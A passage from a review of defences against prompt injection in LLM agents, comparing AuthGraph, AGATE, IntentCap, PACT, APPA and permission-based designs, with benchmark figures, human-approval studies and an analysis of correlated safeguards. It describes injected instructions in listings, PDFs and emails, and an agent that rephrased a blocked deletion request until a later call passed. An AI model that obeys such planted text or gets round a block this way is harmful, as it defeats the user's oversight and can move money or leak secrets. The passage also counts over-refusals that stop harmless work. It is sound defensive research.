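The agent then works normally and reads whatever it needs, including hostile text. A second model turns the record of the agent's actions into a graph of what led to what. Before each call, a checker compares that graph with the clean plan and looks for the sensitive value in the raw output of the permitted tool. Suppose a doctored hotel listing leads the agent to try to book a fraudulent flight. The booking tool is the right one and the flight code has the right format, but the code doesn't appear in the flight search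 results, so the checker blocks the booking.

All these labels are inferred, because language models write the plan and decide the cases that simple text matching can't. The results below are for GPT-4o.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
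| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

AuthGraph did much better than the others on open-ended tasks, though GPT-4o mini still completed only 37% of them with it, compared with 50% without a defense. AuthGraph nearly doubled the time per task and used about four times as many tokens. Without its rule about sources, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%.

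The better results on open-ended work are probably due in large part to replanning. The planning model can mark a step as depending on what the agent finds, and list in advance the tools the agent may use there. When the agent reaches that step, the planning model reads what the agent found and extends the plan, which brings outside text back into the planning. The list of tools limits the damage, but the claim that no attacker can influence the plan holds only for the part written beforehand. Wang and colleagues accept this, and exclude requests such as "do what the email says" from what AuthGraph protects. They also acknowledge that the check passes if an attacker corrupts the permitted source itself, such as the flight search.

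### Approvals that run out

The agent's own record of an approval can be wrong, as EAL-BENCH showed, and a harmful value may pass through several actions before it does damage. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the history of approvals and the history of values outside the language model. An approval covers one exact request in one session, so a different recipient needs a new approval. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Only the software that shows the user an approval prompt can record an approval, so a sentence in a document saying "the manager has approved this" has no effect.

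AGATE also stores fingerprints of short fragments of what the agent reads. When the agent tries to send something across a protected boundary, AGATE looks for those fragments in the request. This check is meant to catch harm that isn't visible in any single step. For example, a maintenance guide might tell the agent to copy a "checksum" from a local file into a public internet record, when the value is really a password. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine on their own.

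The tests used simulated business tools. In one scenario, a file in the agent's memory falsely stated that the user had given permanent approval for refunds. AGATE refused the refund when the operator had not pre-approved any tools. In another scenario, AGATE refused a request connected with deleting email. The agent then changed the request's parameters, and a later call to the deletion tool went through, because matching copied text works only while the text stays recognizable.

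The same matching interferes with legitimate work, because much of what office agents do is copy text from one place to another. AGATE refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight refusals to legitimate reuse of text and two to mistaken matches on file names. They didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. They also didn't compare the same attacks on the same platform with and without enforcement, so the study doesn't establish how much protection AGATE adds.

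*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) goes further with IntentCap, a system that issues permissions, called leases, for a single task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and file one issue in a named code repository. IntentCap handles this request in four steps.

1. Software labels each piece of text as the user's request, workflow instructions, a tool's definition or something observed while working.
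2. A language model drafts a lease to create one issue, after which the lease expires.
3. Ordinary code checks that each field came from the source that owns it. Only the user's request may supply the repository's name, while the PDFs may supply text for the body.
4. The agent files the issue, which uses up the lease.

Hidden text in a PDF therefore can't redirect the issue to an attacker's repository. The same rule catches honest mistakes, such as the agent reading a table heading as the repository's name. IntentCap also refuses to take destinations or approvals from a document the user pasted into the request. The labels of Shi, Du and colleagues are weaker here because they give everything in a user's message, including pasted text, the highest trust.

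Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from four benchmarks. IntentCap wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events, and in a separate test it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When they merged the four sources into one trusted category, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). This is good evidence that IntentCap's accuracy depends on distinguishing between sources. But recorded events don't change in response to a refusal, and Zheng and colleagues leave attacks on the labeling and attack success rates for a complete working agent to future work. These figures are more comparable to PACT's results with perfect labels than to PACT's results on AgentDojo.

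### A ratio of trust to risk

All these designs sort information into a few categories. In the second version of their paper, Shi, Du and colleagues use numbers instead. Their first version refused any high-risk action whose plan cited a low-trust belief. The second calculates

trust-to-risk ratio = (T_B × T_I) ÷ R_P.

T_B is trust in the agent's beliefs, the product of scores for the source, the model's confidence and the consistency of its answers. T_I is trust in the plan, the product of scores for the tool and for the safety of what it will return. R_P is the risk, the highest of three scores for how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects spread. If the ratio of trust to risk reaches an upper threshold, the software acts without asking the user. It asks the user if the ratio falls between the upper threshold and a lower one, and refuses if the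 ratio is below both.

A sliding scale has an obvious attraction, since a slightly doubtful source may be good enough for a minor action. The difficulty is in the numbers. In the paper's main example, an advertisement on a web page contains hidden text telling the agent to transfer money. The source scores 0.1 and the model's confidence in its reading of the text scores 0.9, so T_B = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The plan scores 0.3 and the risk is 1.0:

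0.09 × 0.3 ÷ 1.0 = 0.027.

The arithmetic is right, and 0.027 is far below the example's threshold of 1.5, so the software should refuse under the stated rule. But in the example, it asks the user whether to proceed.

The example also departs from the definition. It leaves out the consistency score, and the 0.3 measures how well the transfer fits what the user was doing, which is not a factor in T_I. The paper's other example, about the phone agent that tapped too fast, adds a separate factor for the agent's "scheme." Each extra factor below 1 lowers the result, so a threshold that suits five factors will be too strict for six. Even five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59. An action with a risk of 0.6 would then score 0.98, and the paper suggests refusing anything below about 1.0.

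The thresholds cause a more basic problem. Trust can't exceed 1, so a payment with a risk of 0.9 can score at most 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, however well supported it is. The phone example uses a threshold of 1.2, but Shi, Du and colleagues don't say whether this is the upper or lower threshold. If it is the upper one, the software will ask a person about every such payment, which is a sensible policy and much like the first version's. If it is the lower one, the software will refuse them all. They give a bank transfer a risk of 1.0, so with a lower threshold of 1.0, the software would refuse a transfer that the user asked for directly, with total trust of 0.99, without giving the user a chance to confirm it.

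Better thresholds could fix that, but someone would first have to calibrate the scores by showing, for example, that sources rated 0.1 mislead agents much more often than sources rated 0.5. The paper assigns its scores by hand and doesn't test whether they predict harm. Including the model's confidence is also risky because the model that Hu and colleagues misled with one true sentence reported 98% confidence in its wrong answer.

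### When the task depends on outside information

Whether software uses labels or scores, much of the work people want from agents requires acting on what a stranger wrote. Paying an invoice, for example, means using an account number that somebody else supplied. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, point out that prompts in AgentDojo and AgentDyn often leave sensitive values to be found only in untrusted text. They built a larger benchmark in which the user's request contains those values. A value from anywhere else is then suspect, which makes provenance much more informative. But people often ask an agent to pay a bill so that they don't have to type in the details.

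Strict label tracking makes this worse over a long task. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, show that if an agent starts with label L₀ and reads items with labels a₁ to aₙ, its label becomes

L₀ ∧ a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ,

where ∧ keeps the lower trust and only the readers that both labels allow. Each item can lower the label or leave it alone, and no further reading can raise it, so a single public web page can rule out important actions for the rest of the task.

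APPA offers ways to recover. A person or a pre-approved rule can authorize one exact call without changing the agent's label. Trusted code can clean the data. The agent can also have a disposable copy of itself read the page. Before the copy opens it, the agent fixes the form of the answer, such as a ticket number and a severity level from a short list. The copy returns only those fields, and the software discards the rest.

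Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on 20 multi-step office tasks that they wrote themselves. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of runs and no attack succeeded. It completed 56.5% without the disposable copies and 35% without the suggested remedies, and still no attack succeeded. Blocking alone was enough to stop the attacks in this test, but most of the completed runs depended on the ways of recovering. Two versions of FIDES completed 36–46% of runs across three models, and attacks succeeded in 26–35%. However, the FIDES policies lacked several rules that these tasks were designed to test, such as limits on exact recipients, so the gap doesn't mean that FIDES is weaker in general.

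The researchers left AgentDojo out because current frontier models already resist its standard attacks without any defence. This matters when interpreting the results for PACT and AuthGraph, which come from older models. On a new model, the same defence might still prevent some tasks from being completed while stopping few or none of those attacks. It would be useful against attacks that the model doesn't resist by itself.

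A fixed form also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a misled copy can return a false value that fits the form, and that the developer decides whether to treat that value as trusted.

These systems would therefore handle the email about the supplier's new bank account differently from the earlier defences. PACT would treat the account number as a target and not accept it from an email. IntentCap would probably require the manager to supply it. AuthGraph's checker would block the payment if the plan requires the number to come from the supplier records. If the plan allows the supplier's emails as a source, the payment would go through, because the thief is writing from the supplier's real mailbox and the provenance is the same as for an honest message. Any of the systems could also fail if the assistant had copied the number into its notes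 on Tuesday and the note had lost the email's label by Friday.

PACT allows for genuine changes of account. A trusted procedure can certify a value for one role only, and the value keeps the record of where it came from. If a clerk phoned the supplier on a known number and confirmed the change, the software could certify the new account for payments, and the record would still show that it first arrived by email.

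## Whether permissions are the only dependable place to stop an attack

In the first version of their paper, Shi, Du and colleagues argued that filters and checks on plans will never be reliable enough, so defenders should build on permissions instead. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers will always be able to corrupt some of an agent's beliefs.
2. Nobody can verify the step from belief to intention, because it happens inside a language model.
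3. Software can enforce permissions with certainty.
4. Security must therefore rest on permissions.

The conclusion is somewhat too broad, because a system can enforce the wrong rule with certainty. The most defensible version of the argument is only that permissions limit the worst case. If a thief controls everything the accounts assistant believes and plans, the assistant's training won't help, but a $5,000 cap on payments still holds.

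In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated a worst case in which the model always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library. Every episode ended in a severe action when the only defences were warnings in the prompt, source marking and a detector, but none did when a monitor allowed only what the current task needed. The first result follows from their assumption that a compromised model gets past the prompt-based defences. The monitor, however, was working code that checked each request.

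### Testing the premises

The first premise, that attackers can always corrupt an agent's beliefs, is probably true, but corrupting them may still be hard. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's trade-off supports the premise wherever an agent can't tell a genuine claim from an invented one. They also found that SecAlign, a form of training against injection, made a model more likely to send email when the user had authorized it only to read.

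The best models, however, now resist planted commands very well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, a setting in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action. Without that safeguard, an average of 0.09% succeeded. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted to the current ones might do better. The models could also fail in about 4% of similar scenarios and still show no failures in a sample of 72.

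The second premise holds if "verify" means "prove." *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a model's internal activity to predict unauthorized actions. At a setting that raised false alarms on 10% of harmless actions in AgentDojo, it flagged 7% of injected actions in one open model and 9% in another, no better than flagging at random. The agents had mistaken the planted text for the user's instructions, so they believed the actions were authorized, and the classifier was measuring that belief.

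Checks on planned actions can still be useful even if they can't guarantee safety. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Anthropic's classifier. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the quality of the code. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 attack variants that differed in details such as how they wrote a recipient or a web address. A list of allowed tools would have let through 27 of them, simple input checks 18, more careful checks 6, and permissions tied to the task 1. The simple and careful checks performed equally well against attackers who didn't vary these details, so a test without such variants would not have shown the difference.

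The researchers also ran two small open models against fixed attacks. The smaller model requested the attacker's action in 64% of episodes and the larger in 84%, and the task-based monitor admitted 1.3% and 7.7% respectively. With source marking plus a detector, the models obeyed in 12% and 0% of episodes. This defence therefore did better than the monitor on the larger model, even though only the monitor offers a guarantee. A persistent attacker might reverse that result.

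### What permissions leave out

In the worst-case simulation, the task-based monitor let through only actions the agent had permission to take. The agent put a false statement in a report it was supposed to write, or a phishing link in an email it was supposed to send. This happened in 23.1% of episodes, and stricter checks on inputs wouldn't have helped.

Aljumaily and colleagues scored severity by tool, so a false report counted as 3 out of 10 whether it misstated a lunch menu or the pressure in a boiler. The average severity of the remaining harm, 0.69 out of 10, therefore doesn't show that this harm is small, although defenders of permissions could cite it as evidence.

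An agent needs no permissions to give harmful advice. Suppose the accounts assistant wrongly tells the manager that the supplier has confirmed its new account. The manager may then make the payment by hand, without the assistant needing permission to pay. The company can guard against this by applying its list of approved payees to payments made by people, but that kind of check can't protect someone who asks an agent whether to get vaccinated.

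Permissions also depend on who writes the rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that AgentSpec, which uses a language model to write rules, produced only 70.96% of the rules it needed. People often make their rules too broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that pre-approved some commands. It reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% pre-approve programs such as Python, which has much the same effect because Python will run whatever code the agent gives it.

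The best reply is that a company can read, test and correct a written rule before the agent starts work, but it can't do that with a model's judgment. Anthropic did something like this when it made auto mode ignore rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

Tight permissions also prevent agents from doing some useful work, as the results for CaMeL showed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Aljumaily and colleagues report a much smaller loss, with 98% of ordinary tasks completed under their best monitor, but they assumed that legitimate actions not covered by any policy would come up only 5% of the time. An agent that handles a company's email would probably need to take such actions more often.

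### The move to layered defence

In the second version of their paper, Shi, Du and colleagues no longer rely on permissions alone. They now say that filters are useful because they make attacks harder and remove most of the opportunistic ones. For intentions, they want agents to produce code or reasoning that someone can audit before the agent acts, though they acknowledge that standard tools for this don't exist. They still call permission "the *final* control point," but think it should take account of where the agent's beliefs came from and how uncertain the model is.

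The paper still concludes that permission management is the most practical approach to constraints that can be verified. So permissions remain the first choice but are no longer the only one. This position is easier to defend and doesn't depend on the paper's undecidability proof, which showed less than the paper claimed.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that developers use fixed controls wherever they can state a rule outside the model, and use training, filters and monitoring to reduce the risk that remains. It also warns that components that are safe separately can become unsafe when a model chains them together.

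### What a person must see to judge an action

When no rule can settle whether an action is acceptable, designers usually ask the user. The user can only judge what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). Prompts tend to show a command instead of its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any command it contains.

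Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Practitioners' decisions about whether to let an agent act depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The researchers recommend that permission prompts make consequences and reversibility clear, and distinguish what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent could reasonably respond to a refusal by trying the same thing another way.

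For the accounts assistant, the prompt "Pay the supplier $4,000?" leaves out what the user needs to know to judge the payment. A better prompt would include the facts that the account number is new, that it came from an email on Tuesday, that nobody has confirmed it, and that the bank may not be able to reverse the payment. Shi, Du and colleagues propose something similar for their hostile advertisement example, in which the confirmation box names the web page as the source and the software highlights the advertisement. Prompts like these require the provenance tracking that systems such as PACT provide.

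### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of the requests are harmless, so the rate doesn't show how often users would catch a dangerous one. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

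The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was testing a product it wanted people to adopt. But developers report similar behavior. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

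*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better by deciding in advance what an agent may do. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group approved each action, another had a model review them, and a third wrote standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action.

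The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers did. This is probably because seven of Yan's 18 actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many safe ones. An attack on a working agent is more like Anthropic's test.

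An attacker can also keep sending requests until a reviewer approves one. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each bad request, independently of the others, at least one of 25 will get through 93% of the time. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, human review without a monitor failed in at least 92.6% of episodes, even when the reviewer never tired. One remedy is an approval budget, which has the software automatically refuse further requests after a set number.

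The same simulation suggests that people are more useful for reviewing permitted actions after the agent has read untrusted text than for approving severe actions. Asking them to approve severe actions added nothing to the best monitor, which had already blocked those. Asking them about permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut successful attacks by the compromised model from 23.1% to 8.7%, and required 0.57 approval prompts per ordinary task. The reviewer's skill and fatigue were assumptions, so these numbers are illustrations rather than predictions of what real people would do.

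### Security as a problem between people and agents

Wang and colleagues conclude from such failures that researchers should redesign the human's role instead of trying to remove it. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked for approval during a task, 16 let users limit the agent's scope and 14 let them write policies. None used a model to check actions against the user's intent, although researchers had published several ways to do so.

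They give five reasons why people are indispensable. Requests are often too vague to check an action against, and only the user knows some of the missing information. A model that judges another model is open to the same attacks. A rule the user states directly is more reliable than a model's guess about what the user wants. Companies that build LLM agents have also chosen, independently of each other, to keep people involved.

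The last reason soon became outdated. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several Claude Code plans, so a classifier now makes most of these decisions. It hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Its results also weaken the claim that human review is more reliable, at least for spotting dangerous commands.

The point about missing information is stronger, because even a better classifier can't determine whether the manager meant to pay this month's invoice early. People also seem to consider a question more carefully when it is about what they want. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions, though many of the plan rejections probably concern quality rather than safety.

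Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that human review can't scale with the example of browser security warnings, which people ignored until designers made them rarer and clearer. They also want models to draft policies for users to edit, and cite a system that predicts users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and a system trained on approvals given out of fatigue will learn to approve too much. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so a program that approved everything would match their decisions 97% of the time.

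### Logs and recovery

Once the money has gone, the company needs to know why the assistant sent it. Shi, Du and colleagues propose a minimal log that links each action to the beliefs behind it. For the payment to the thief, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and event | Friday, 10:02, permission check |
| Action | Pay $4,000 to the new account |
| Belief used | The supplier has changed banks |
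| Label | Email from the supplier's address, Tuesday |
| Trust | Evidence adequate, source verified, high overall |
| Decision | Referred to the manager, who approved it |
| Reason | High-risk action based on high-trust beliefs |

With this entry, the company can trace the payment to the email and search for every other action that relied on it.

Like the authorization check, the log covers only the beliefs that the agent cited, so it can't show where a belief came from if the agent cited a note that had lost its source. The lifecycle survey recommends also recording which documents the agent retrieved, the inputs to each tool, the user's approvals and the model version. Software can record all of these without relying on the agent's account of its reasons. The agent must also be unable to edit the log. Shi, Du and colleagues list deleting logs among the hardest actions to undo.

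Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing their agents' actions, even though many said they would grant more autonomy to agents whose work they could observe or reverse.

Whether a company can recover from an attack depends on what the agent did. The company can restore a deleted file from a backup and replace a leaked password, but it can't undo the disclosure of someone's salary to a stranger. It may also have to quarantine the agent's memories, withdraw a tool's permissions or return to an earlier version of the model, and the survey advises preparing instructions for this in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests letting agents take tentative actions before anyone approves them, with a way to roll back the changes if approval is refused. If a payment stayed pending for a day, the real supplier would have time to answer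 a notice about its supposed new account.

### When layers are independent

The usual case for layered defence relies on multiplication. If each of two checks misses 10% of attacks, and they fail independently, together they miss 1%. Now suppose that the checks have a shared weakness, so that 5% of attacks get past both every time. Each check still misses 10% overall if it also misses 5.26% of the remaining attacks independently. The share that gets past both is then

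0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053.

| Number of checks, each missing 10% | Attacks missed if independent | Attacks missed with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Multiplying the failure rates makes the pair of checks look about five times better than it is, and the third check adds almost nothing. An attacker who finds the shared weakness can use it every time, so the real failure rate may be even higher than 5.3%.

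In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier allowed 116. If their mistakes had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. The published overlap implies that 110 did. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have let 110 dangerous commands through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone.

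Checks are likely to fail together when they rely on the same information or the same model. The classifier in *The Agent Knew* shared the agent's mistake because it read the agent's own belief. A manager who approves a payment from the assistant's summary relies on the same email as the assistant. Checking the number against supplier records that the assistant can't edit is closer to independent, because a false email doesn't change those records.

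Extra layers of defense can help a great deal against ordinary attacks without changing the worst case. When Aljumaily and colleagues added source marking and a detector to their best monitor, the simulated success rate of a single disguised attack fell from 4% to 0.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 98% to 93%. When the model was fully compromised, the attack success rate stayed at 23.1% because both additions failed along with the model.
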